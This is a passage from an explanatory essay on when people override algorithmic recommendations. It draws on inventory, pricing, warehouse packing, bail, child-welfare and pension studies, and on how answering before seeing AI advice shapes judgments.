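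The experiment suggests changing override rights so that buyers can veto removals of new parts but need stronger reasons to keep old ones. The researchers did not test that rule, and it would presumably also block a few good overrides of older parts.

Another study of a car parts retailer provides nearly all the figures for the table of good and bad overrides. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* reports that Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole examined stocking decisions in one product category. Managers overrode the software in about 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode it when they probably should not have. That leaves about 10% of decisions as good overrides, so roughly four out of five overrides were probably bad. In another 10% of decisions, they accepted a recommendation they could possibly have improved. Managers did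 better with new products and products with volatile demand.

The managers did worse when independent store owners put pressure on them. These owners were anxious about cash and suspected that the software was a ploy to sell them more stock. Managers reduced the stock in only 7% of their overrides for company-owned stores but in 37% of those for independent stores, where they often rejected parts that would probably have sold. In the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied, decreases were more trustworthy than increases, but here they reflected pressure from owners. A screen that treated every increase as suspect and every decrease as prudent would suit those companies but do harm here.

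### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a field experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the sales forecast used by the algorithm that managed inventory. Allowing these changes raised profits by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software.

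In an appendix, Kesavan and colleagues work out when a person's changes make forecasts more accurate. Let *e* be the software's forecast minus actual demand, and let *h* be the amount the merchant adds or subtracts. The error of the final forecast is *e* + *h*, and its variance (how widely the errors scatter) is

var(e + h) = var(e) + var(h) + 2 cov(e, h)

The merchant's changes always add some scatter of their own, which is the term var(h). They pay for it only if they tend to run opposite to the software's errors, so that the covariance is negative and large enough. Merchants can therefore have real information and still make forecasts worse, if they apply it too erratically. In the experiment, the changes alone added 2,361.16 to the variance, but the covariance was −2,064.82, so the total effect was

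2,361.16 − 2 × 2,064.82 = −1,768.48

and forecasts became more accurate. Correcting a constant bias contributed almost nothing, since the merchants' average change was only 0.32. They must have known which forecasts were too high and which were too low.

The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the net gain from overrides. Kesavan and colleagues ranked all 17,476 products in the experiment this way, multiplying the units sold the year before by the margin on each. Overrides significantly reduced profits for some groups of products further down the ranking. Among established products, merchants still changed the forecast for 79% of the low-margin half, compared with 82% of the high-margin half. The soup company might therefore gain more by drawing a planner's attention to the few products that earn most of its money than by trying to lower her overall override rate.

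As in the earlier trial, overrides raised profits especially for new products. But they also raised profits on established products with high margins, whereas Kesavan and Kushwaha had found that overrides hurt mature products. One possible reason is that the merchants changed an input and the algorithm still decided what to stock, while the buyers in the earlier trial vetoed the final decision. Changing an input lets a person add information without redoing the calculation. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of override in the same company, though, and the trials also differed in their software and tasks.

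### What the price managers at Zara saw

The buyers of car parts often had information that the software lacked. At the fashion chain Zara, managers seem to have overridden recommendations mainly because they were pursuing a different goal. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied software that recommended prices each week during end-of-season sales. It recommended the prices with the highest expected revenue, and one manager for each country made the final decision.

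In a pilot, the software had raised revenue from clearance sales by 5.8%. Yet in the winter sales of 2010, managers followed only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46.4% where a franchise partner did. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving alone. The median price cut was zero in the recommendations and about 20% in the managers' decisions.

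Before the software arrived, managers cut a price when the remaining stock looked likely to outlast the sale. This can lose money. If a shop can sell either 80 of its 100 coats at €60 or all of them at €40, it takes in €4,800 at the higher price and only €4,000 at the lower one. The new screen still prominently displayed the same stock figures. Managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommended price for each extra week a group of products would take to sell out.

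In 2011 Zara changed the screen to show the figure the software was designed to maximise, which was revenue so far as a share of what the initial stock would have fetched at regular prices. This had no detectable effect on how often managers followed recommendations. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the share followed by managers of Zara's own stores. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the revenue figure meant little to managers until they had something to compare it with.

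The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so the comparison group also saw the new figures, which it had helped to design. Franchise managers also started lower and had more room to catch up. Among them, the quarter who had followed the fewest recommendations rose by 15.3 points, while the quarter who had followed the most fell by 4.7. Part of this could be ordinary fluctuation, since people with an unusually low or high figure in one season tend to be closer to average in the next. Revenue improved over the same period, but the study did not isolate the screen's contribution or check how many of the lost overrides had been good.

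Zara's franchise managers followed slightly more recommendations when they had more prices to set, but managers of Zara's own stores followed fewer. These store managers seem to have gone back to an old shortcut of merging several price groups into one, which left them with fewer decisions the following week. People under pressure may fall back on an old habit instead of accepting what the software proposes, unless the design makes accepting it easier.

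### Recommending what people will do anyway

A designer can change the recommendation instead of trying to change how people respond to it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where software told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to fill boxes as tightly as possible. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing on average.

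Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. In "information deviations", the packer has information the algorithm lacks and uses it to find a better solution, such as squashing a soft jacket into a smaller box. In "complexity deviations", the instructions would work but are laborious to carry out, so she takes a larger box.

Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjusted its instructions accordingly. They randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. For the packages that the new algorithm targeted, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time instead of 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The effect on the whole warehouse would be smaller, because most packages didn't have this problem.

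This reduced overrides without persuading or hindering anyone. A packer who would have struggled with a small box and then fetched a bigger one could start with a suitable box. When the prediction is wrong, some packages will go out in a bigger box than the packer would have needed, but an oversized box costs little.

In forecasting, the same approach could be expensive. If the soup company trained its software to predict the planner's changes, the software would learn to cut the forecast when a customer leaves, as she did in January. It would also learn to add 50 cases where she tends to do so on a hunch, and to triple the predicted effect of a promotion. Her override rate would fall, but the factory would still make soup that nobody buys. The company would first have to check which kinds of changes had brought her past forecasts closer to actual sales, and train the software only on those.

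## What happens when a law or an employer makes the recommendation the presumption?

Alibaba changed its software's instructions to suit its packers, but a legislature or an employer can instead tell people to follow the recommendation unless they have grounds to depart from it. The recommendation is then a presumption, which differs from a default on a screen. If the soup company merely fills in the forecast of 1,400, the planner can type over it without anyone noticing. If a company rule says that the forecast stands unless she has grounds to change it, her change goes on record as a departure. If she cuts the order and the soup runs out, her manager can ask why she departed from the forecast. She could have pointed to the rule in her defense if she had kept the 1,400 and ended up with unsold soup.

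### Bail by telephone

After an arrest in the United States, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Often the judge requires money bail, and defendants who can't post the sum stay in jail. Kentucky has used algorithms to assess defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version in use from March 2011 was a checklist that gave a defendant, for example, seven points for already having a case pending and two for having no verified local address. Totals of 0–5 meant a low risk of missing court or being rearrested, 6–13 a moderate risk and 14–24 a high one. Within 24 hours of the arrest, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case, sometimes mentioning the risk level, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

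In June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. Officers now had to report the risk level on every call. A judge who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The Intercept (2020) reports on a 2018 study of Kentucky's law by Megan Stevenson, a law professor. In the months after the law changed, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those at low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. The median Kentucky judge overruled the presumption about two thirds of the time, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

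The override rate is strikingly high for a legal presumption, partly because of where the legislature set the cutoff. A risk score only ranks defendants, so the legislature had to decide which scores should lead to release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that 90% of cases fell in the low and moderate groups, while judges had been releasing only 32% of all defendants without money bail. To match that existing rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It chose scores below 14 because it wanted judges to jail fewer people.

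So a Kentucky judge who overrode the recommendation may have accepted the algorithm's prediction that a defendant was a moderate risk and still thought that moderate-risk defendants should have to post money bail. The four boxes of right and wrong recommendations don't fit such a case well, because the disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and no later event can show which view was right.

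The fading also contrasts with the Bronx, where the effect of a default of ten opioid tablets lasted through the following year. Doctors there could keep the default by doing nothing, but a Kentucky judge had to state a decision by phone whether or not she followed the presumption. Following it was therefore little easier than departing from it, and The Intercept notes that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

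### Does a recommendation give judges cover?

Even a temporary effect needs explaining, because the scores existed before the law did. If a recommendation only tells judges how risky a defendant is, it should not have changed the decisions of judges who already knew the risk level. Albright argues that the recommendation changed how much blame a judge could expect if a release went wrong.

Her model assumes that judges weigh two kinds of blame. Suppose that a judge counts the blame for jailing a person as 2, and the blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime as 10. If she sets money bail, there is a 50% chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. (If he pays and then offends, nobody can accuse her of having been soft.) If she releases him without money bail, there is a 15% chance that he offends. Her expected blame is

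money bail: 0.5 × 2 = 1
release: 0.15 × 10 = 1.5

so she sets money bail. Now the legislature recommends release for defendants like him. If he offends, she can say that she followed the law, and her share of the blame drops from 10 to 5. Release now costs her 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and she lets him go. Her estimate of the risk is still 15%.

To test this, Albright used about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, from a baseline of 31%, rose by 15 percentage points more than the share of high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

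A closer comparison uses defendants on either side of the line. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release someone who scored just under 14 than someone who scored 14. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law. Judges heard "moderate" for the first defendant and "high" for the second, who was also more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants with a score of 14 got such a release.

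There is a complication. The law also made officers report the risk level on every call, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates how many by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 9.9 points after the law and had grown by only 2.0. If judges who newly heard the label caused that growth, they account for about 2.0 ÷ 9.9, or 20%, of cases. Suppose, to be cautious, that the label explains all of the earlier 6.5-point gap at the upper line. Its full effect when every judge hears it would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 8.1 points, and what remains for the recommendation is

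6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 ≈ 4.6 points

or roughly 29% of the 16% baseline. This agrees with Albright's own conclusion that the recommendation by itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The estimates are somewhat noisy because the data include less than three months before the law. A separate check supports them, though. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors at all, lenient decisions rose by about 15 points, although no judge needed a score to see that these defendants were low risk.

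The results show fairly convincingly that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. They are weaker evidence that it does so by protecting judges from blame. Because the recommendation came from the legislature, some judges may have felt obliged to follow it. Others may have taken it as a sign of what their colleagues considered normal. Albright says only that her results are consistent with reduced liability, and otherwise relies on anecdotes. In New York, for example, judges often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

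Elections offer a better test, because judges have the most to fear from blame just before one. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that shortly before the vote, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

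A recommendation can protect officials from blame when they follow it and expose them to blame when they don't, whichever way it points. Kentucky's law made it safer for judges to release people, while a recommendation to detain makes release riskier for them. An agency that sets a cautious threshold should expect staff to follow the resulting recommendations most closely when they are frightened, even in cases where they have a good reason not to.

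### Who gets the benefit of the presumption?

An earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), covers 383,080 initial bail decisions for male defendants by 563 Kentucky judges. After the law took effect, judges overrode the presumption of release more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Differences in risk level did not explain the gap, and the charges and criminal histories that judges could see did not meaningfully explain it either.

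Much of the gap among low-risk defendants came from differences between judges. Judges in counties with a larger white population responded more to the law, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who followed it. The statewide gap would have widened even if each judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. Among moderate-risk defendants, however, a gap appeared even between people who came before the same judge in the same month. Albright calls this evidence suggestive, and one possible explanation she raises is that judges interpret the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race.

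None of this would have been visible in a statewide override rate. It is particularly hard to tell whether bail overrides were sound, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a new offence if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed methods for estimating the quality of overrides despite this gap. They found that 90% of the judges in their setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better.

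This supports a presumption for most judges but not all. The car parts chain could write a rule giving its buyers more freedom with new parts, where their overrides had helped, but a legislature can hardly give one judge more freedom than another because her past overrides were better. A court could, however, show each judge her own record. The comparison also measures overrides only by misconduct before trial. A judge may care that a defendant would lose his job after a week in jail, but her score would not reflect that.

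### Written reasons in New Jersey

If a court sets release terms that depart from a risk assessment's recommendation, the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021) requires it to explain why in the document that authorises the release.

Higher courts have enforced New Jersey's rule. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a trial judge had released a defendant whom pretrial services recommended detaining, and had given no written explanation. The state Supreme Court sent the case back so that the judge could write one. In Kentucky, no higher court reviewed the reason when a judge gave "flight risk". The trials of written justifications in medicine could not separate the effect of having to write a reason from the effect of expecting someone to read it, and New Jersey's rule also combines the two.

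The rule fits poorly with the rest of the state's bail law, which presumes release for most defendants and allows detention only on clear and convincing evidence. When the tool recommends detention, a judge who follows that presumption and releases the defendant must explain why she departed from the recommendation.

In *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court also considered the case of Hassan Travis, who was accused of an armed robbery. Travis had no convictions and had never failed to appear in court. The risk assessment tool gave him the lowest possible score, 1 out of 6, for both the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime. The system still recommended detention, because a separate part of it did so for anyone charged with certain offences, including first-degree robbery, whatever their score. A court rule at the time allowed judges to treat such a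 recommendation as sufficient grounds for detention. The trial judge listed the recommendation among several reasons for keeping Travis in jail.

The Supreme Court changed the rule so that a recommendation based only on the charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, where the statute presumes detention. A judge can still follow the recommendation, but she has to find support for it in the facts of the case, which limits how far she can shift responsibility for the decision onto it.

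In Mercedes's case, the trial judge had released him against two recommendations. Because the judge had explained his decision, the Supreme Court could examine each of his reasons. According to the summary published with the Supreme Court's decision, he was right to correct the tool for counting a shooting charge as a pending case when it did not meet the definition. But he was wrong to treat two drug convictions as one, to give little weight to nine missed court dates, and to discount evidence because he doubted an informant, which was not a question for that hearing. The court sent the case back for a new decision.

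The written reasons revealed one sound correction and several doubtful judgments, where a log entry would have shown only a single override. Of these, only the correction is useful for improving the tool. But this kind of review takes a lot of work, and a supreme court can do it for very few cases.

### Child welfare, job centres and insurers

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a presumption earlier in a case, when someone phones to report that a child may be in danger. A screening tool uses county records to give the report a score from 1 to 20. Call staff decide whether to send an investigator, but the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor documents an override.

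For a time, a software fault there caused the tool to show staff some wrongly calculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score they saw was wrong than when it was right, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had the caller's account and could look through the family's records themselves. This is some of the best evidence that people can keep making good overrides while a presumption is in force. What counts as a right score is less clear, because the tool predicts whether a child will later be removed from home, which is itself a decision by the authorities.

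Polish job centres had a very different experience. From 2014 an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Clerks had little time for each person, and some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile. The low override rate is weak evidence that the profiles were nearly always right, because clerks would have had trouble checking them in the time available. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the way the government had set it up.

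An employer can also put pressure on staff directly. In the United States, the insurer UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. In 2023 the health news site STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers at a subsidiary expected staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. If the predicted stay was 17 days, even one extra day would miss that target. This target goes beyond choice architecture as defined here, because an employee who misses it may be penalized at work.

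Patients' families sued the company that year, alleging that it let the prediction replace doctors' judgment and cut off care that patients still needed. UnitedHealth denies this and says that the tool guides care planning and does not determine what the insurer will pay for. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

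### Rules that protect the override

Some lawmakers and regulators worry more about people who defer too readily. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, policing and public benefits. Once it applies, providers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. But the article can't ensure that a clerk with a long queue has time to override a recommendation.

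The US Food and Drug Administration addresses the problem through how software presents its advice. Software that advises doctors can escape regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The agency's 2022 guidance favoured software that offered a list of options over software that gave one specific recommendation. Under the more relaxed revision of January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This spares doctors a list padded with poor alternatives. But it depends on someone having correctly judged that only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees only that option has to think of any others herself.

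Ben Green doubts that requirements of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that most people cannot do what the policies expect, because they miss an algorithm's errors and override it in ways that add errors or bias. He also thinks the requirement itself does harm, because an agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and then blame the human when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public be able to review both.

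The Polish clerks fit his argument, and so do the 90% of bail judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm. The call staff in Allegheny County partly counter it, because they used their own information to resist wrong scores. Overriding also has a value that error rates don't measure. Travis could challenge his detention because a judge had to answer for the decision, and his appeal led the court to change a rule that affected other defendants.

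None of this refutes Green's proposal, since an agency could keep its staff's right to override the algorithm and still have to show that they use that right well. The harder, practical objection is that such evidence takes time to collect, and an agency can collect much of it only by letting people work with the algorithm and recording what they do.

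## How does seeing the advice first change a person's judgment?

Ben Green's main worry is that people miss an algorithm's errors, and seeing its advice first may be part of the reason. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It shows its rating and then offers two buttons, one to confirm the rating and one to change it, so officials never have to say what they would have concluded on their own. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may also disagree so rarely because they do not see that 18% figure when they use the tool, and because a second person has to approve any change.

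This is a one-step workflow. In a two-step workflow, the soup company's planner would have to enter her own estimate, say 1,000 cases, before the screen showed the forecast of 1,400.

### Anchoring and commitment

Anchoring on a forecast of 1,400 is a problem because people who adjust from a starting number tend to stop too soon. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could adjust an algorithm's predictions of how well people had performed. They changed 64% of the more accurate predictions and 60% of the least accurate, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Their changes averaged 11.3 percentiles for the more accurate predictions and 9.6 for the least accurate. Participants may have had too little information to tell which predictions were far off. Anchoring would also produce this pattern, because a modest adjustment from whatever number people see can fix a small error but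 hardly reduces a large one.

Committing to an estimate first works in the other direction. Once the planner has typed 1,000, moving to 1,400 means admitting that she was wrong. She also knows why she chose 1,000 but may not know how the software got to 1,400. So she may stick to her own figure even when the forecast is better.

Both effects could occur in the same workflow. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, who answered either before or after seeing an AI recommendation. Answering first made them less susceptible to misleading advice. The paper argues that a first answer gives people something to compare the advice with, which helps them notice when it is misleading. It also cautions that people may become attached to their first answer and refuse to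 revise it when the advice is right. The experiment did not measure which mental process reduced the trainees' susceptibility.

### Measuring how far the advice moved someone

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice as Logg and colleagues did, by dividing how far a person moved from her first estimate by how far that estimate was from the advice. A planner who starts at 1,000, sees the forecast of 1,400 and settles on 1,100 has given the forecast a weight of 0.25. The weight doesn't show whether she was right to move. If the supermarket really is dropping the soup and sales come to 950, she would have done better with a weight of zero.

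The formula also works badly when the first estimate is close to the advice. Suppose she starts at 1,390, sees 1,400, then remembers a promotion and enters 1,450. Her weight is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, although the advice had nothing to do with the change. If she starts at exactly 1,400, the formula divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore left out cases where the advice and the first forecast were less than five units apart, and limited all other weights to between 0 and 1. The average weight on advice from a personal AI was then 0.41, whereas fitting a single weight to all the forecasts together gave 0.55. Two studies can therefore report different weights even if people behaved the same way in both.

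We cannot use the formula in a one-step workflow, because nobody records an initial judgment. If the planner sees a forecast of 1,400 and enters 1,300, she may have had 1,300 in mind all along and ignored the forecast, or she may have been thinking of 900 and moved 80% of the way to the forecast. Asking for her initial estimate would show which happened, but it would also turn the workflow into a two-step one.

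Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, dealt with this by using other people's judgments as a stand-in. For participants who had made no first prediction, they put into the formula the average prediction for the same case by a group that never saw the algorithm. This is a sensible solution, but it produces a different quantity. Take two planners whose initial estimates are 1,000 and 1,300. After seeing the forecast of 1,400, the planner at 1,000 moves 20% of the way, to 1,080, and the planner at 1,300 moves 80% of the way, to 1,380. Their average weight is 0.50. If only their averages are known, the initial figure is 1,150 and the final one 1,230, and the weight comes out as

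(1,230 − 1,150) ÷ (1,400 − 1,150) = 0.32

A researcher who compared 0.32 from a one-step workflow with 0.50 from a two-step workflow might conclude that answering first makes people more open to advice, even though people behave the same way in both. Accuracy is a safer basis for comparison because measuring it requires only the final answers.

### Does answering first improve the final answer?

Green and Yiling Chen compared accuracy in an online experiment with two tasks. In one, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant would be arrested again before trial or fail to appear in court. In the other, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan. Each participant judged 40 real cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The bonus depended on a score for each prediction,

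1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave a defendant a 30% risk would score 0.91 if he stayed out of trouble and 0.51 if he did not.

One group worked without the algorithm. The others saw its prediction alongside the case, already filled in as the answer, with an explanation, with feedback on each outcome, or after recording their own prediction. In both tasks, the people who predicted first and could then revise did best. They did better than the group whose answer was already filled in, which is a direct comparison between a recorded first judgment and a default.

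These findings give designers only limited guidance. People who predict twice also spend more time on each case, and the extra time may be what helped. The participants were members of the public who knew nothing about the defendants beyond a short profile. Green and Chen also found that no version of the screen led people to rely on the algorithm more when it was accurate than when it was not. In the bail task, participants scored an average of 0.768 across all predictions, while the algorithm scored 0.803.

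In an experiment with more deliberate errors, delaying the advice helped people only when the advice was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it had failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick reaction and give people a chance to think.

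The clearest results concern the choice of which ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those meals. Over all meals, the designs made no significant difference. This may be because people who think for themselves also reject some good advice. A rough estimate from the averages fits that explanation. If a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, people given a right suggestion chose correctly about 72% of the time when they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs.

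Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs. A 30-second wait may work as well as a recorded answer, perhaps because people form an opinion while they wait. But each participant tried only two designs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the other designs. On average they trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. The participants who liked and trusted a system most did worst when it was wrong. Liking fell most clearly among people who say they enjoy thinking hard, from 3.75 to 3.44, yet they gained the most from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) rose from 2% to 11% in this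 group, and only from 3% to 6% among everyone else. A company that makes its planners answer first may find that its most careful planners complain the most about the requirement, even though it helps them the most.

A more recent study, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found broadly similar results. Some participants saw the AI's answer together with the faces, while others answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. People who answered first kept 84% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them, and 41% of their wrong answers when it rightly contradicted them. The advice therefore lowered their accuracy from 74% to about 62% in cases where it was wrong, and raised it from 89% to about 96% in cases where it was right. Their overall performance was not significantly different from that of people who saw the advice immediately. Together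 with the results from the trainee teachers, this makes it fairly likely that answering first protects people from bad advice, but much less certain that it improves their decisions on average.

### What happens when the advice is wrong?

Judging first may protect people less than it appears to, because they can still abandon a correct judgment after seeing the advice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this with criminal cases. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also gave a rating, which matched the witness statements in two cases and contradicted them in the third.

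Participants judged each case twice, once with the AI's rating on screen, which they could confirm or change, and once without it. Half saw the AI's rating first, and the other half gave their own judgment first.

In the case where the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Judged before seeing the AI's rating | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Right in their own judgment, without the rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
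| Right when confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The group that had not yet seen the wrong rating scored 66.2%, compared with 36.8% for the group that had, which shows how much the rating hurt people's judgment. But in a two-step workflow, the decision that counts comes after the advice. By then, many people who had first judged correctly had changed their minds, and the two groups scored 43.2% and 34.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

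Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating, 15 who saw it before judging and 10 who judged first. By subtraction, 67 people must have chosen "medium", even though the witness statements and the AI pointed to opposite ends of the scale. They seem to have compromised between the evidence and the advice. An agency that counted only how often its staff accepted a wrong rating would miss this influence, because a change from "high" to "medium" looks like an override.

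A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer evidence, gave much the same result. The AI was wrong in three of the nine cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 among those who had seen it. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. But after those who judged first saw the wrong ratings, only 31.3% of them were right in all three cases, almost the same as the 29.5% of those who saw the ratings first.

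Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and someone else should settle any disagreement. Their data partly support this, because when the advice was wrong, people judged best before seeing it. Those first judgments are useful only if someone keeps and reviews them. A soup company that recorded the planner's 1,000 but acted only on her revised figure would ignore the most independent information it had. The company would still need to show that a supervisor settles disagreements well, which the experiments did not test.

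Advice can also override a person's first answer when several AI systems agree. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made predictions about strangers, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then saw advice from one or more AI systems and gave a final answer. When the systems largely agreed, people relied on them too much, and a single system that disagreed reduced the pressure to conform. Agreement is weaker evidence when systems share the same mistakes, as those trained on the same data may well do.

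A person's first answer may also influence the advice. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial with clinicians in which the clinician's initial answer seemed to influence a language model's supposedly independent analysis, even though the model was instructed to analyse the case first. A designer can prevent this by having the model produce its recommendation before it receives the person's answer.

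### Moving part of the way

People who have already made their own choice usually compromise between it and the advice they then receive. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and could revise their choice. They received a bonus that depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

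The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two recommendations. The aggressive one put 40 percentage points more of the balance into high-risk products than the conservative one. The two groups' final portfolios differed by only about 14 points on the same measure. Across all eleven products, about 37% of the difference between the recommendations appeared in participants' choices (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%).

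Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those who did so moved towards the recommendation. On average, those who revised covered about half the distance to it, a weight on advice of 0.51. The average was 0.41 when participants who changed nothing were counted as zero. A short explanation of the recommendation made no reliable difference.

Some of this caution probably came from overconfidence. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. However, they answered the question after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. Partial adjustment also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the two recommendations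 suited different appetites for risk. A person who wants a safe pension has good reason to ignore an aggressive recommendation.

Everyone in this experiment chose before seeing the recommendation, so it does not show how closely people would have followed the advice if they had seen it immediately. But a similar experiment could measure this, because when advice is random, the pass-through can be calculated from the final choices alone. The soup company could try this in a training exercise by showing a random half of its planners a forecast of 1,400 and the other half 1,200 for the same product. If their average final estimates differed by 100, half of the difference between the forecasts would have passed through. Running the exercise both with and without an initial estimate would give comparable figures for the two workflows.

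Compromises of about this size are common when people answer first. Without practice, the students in Tse and colleagues' study moved about halfway towards the algorithm's forecast. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave slightly more weight to their own first judgment than to an AI's when making their final assessments.

### When does a first judgment help?

Whether going part of the way is a good habit depends on how accurate the person is compared with the algorithm. Suppose that the software's forecasts are typically off by 200 cases, that the planner's own estimates are off by 150, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If she gives the forecast a weight of 0.4, the typical error of her final figure (the square root of the average squared error) is

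√((0.6 × 150)² + (0.4 × 200)²) ≈ 120 cases

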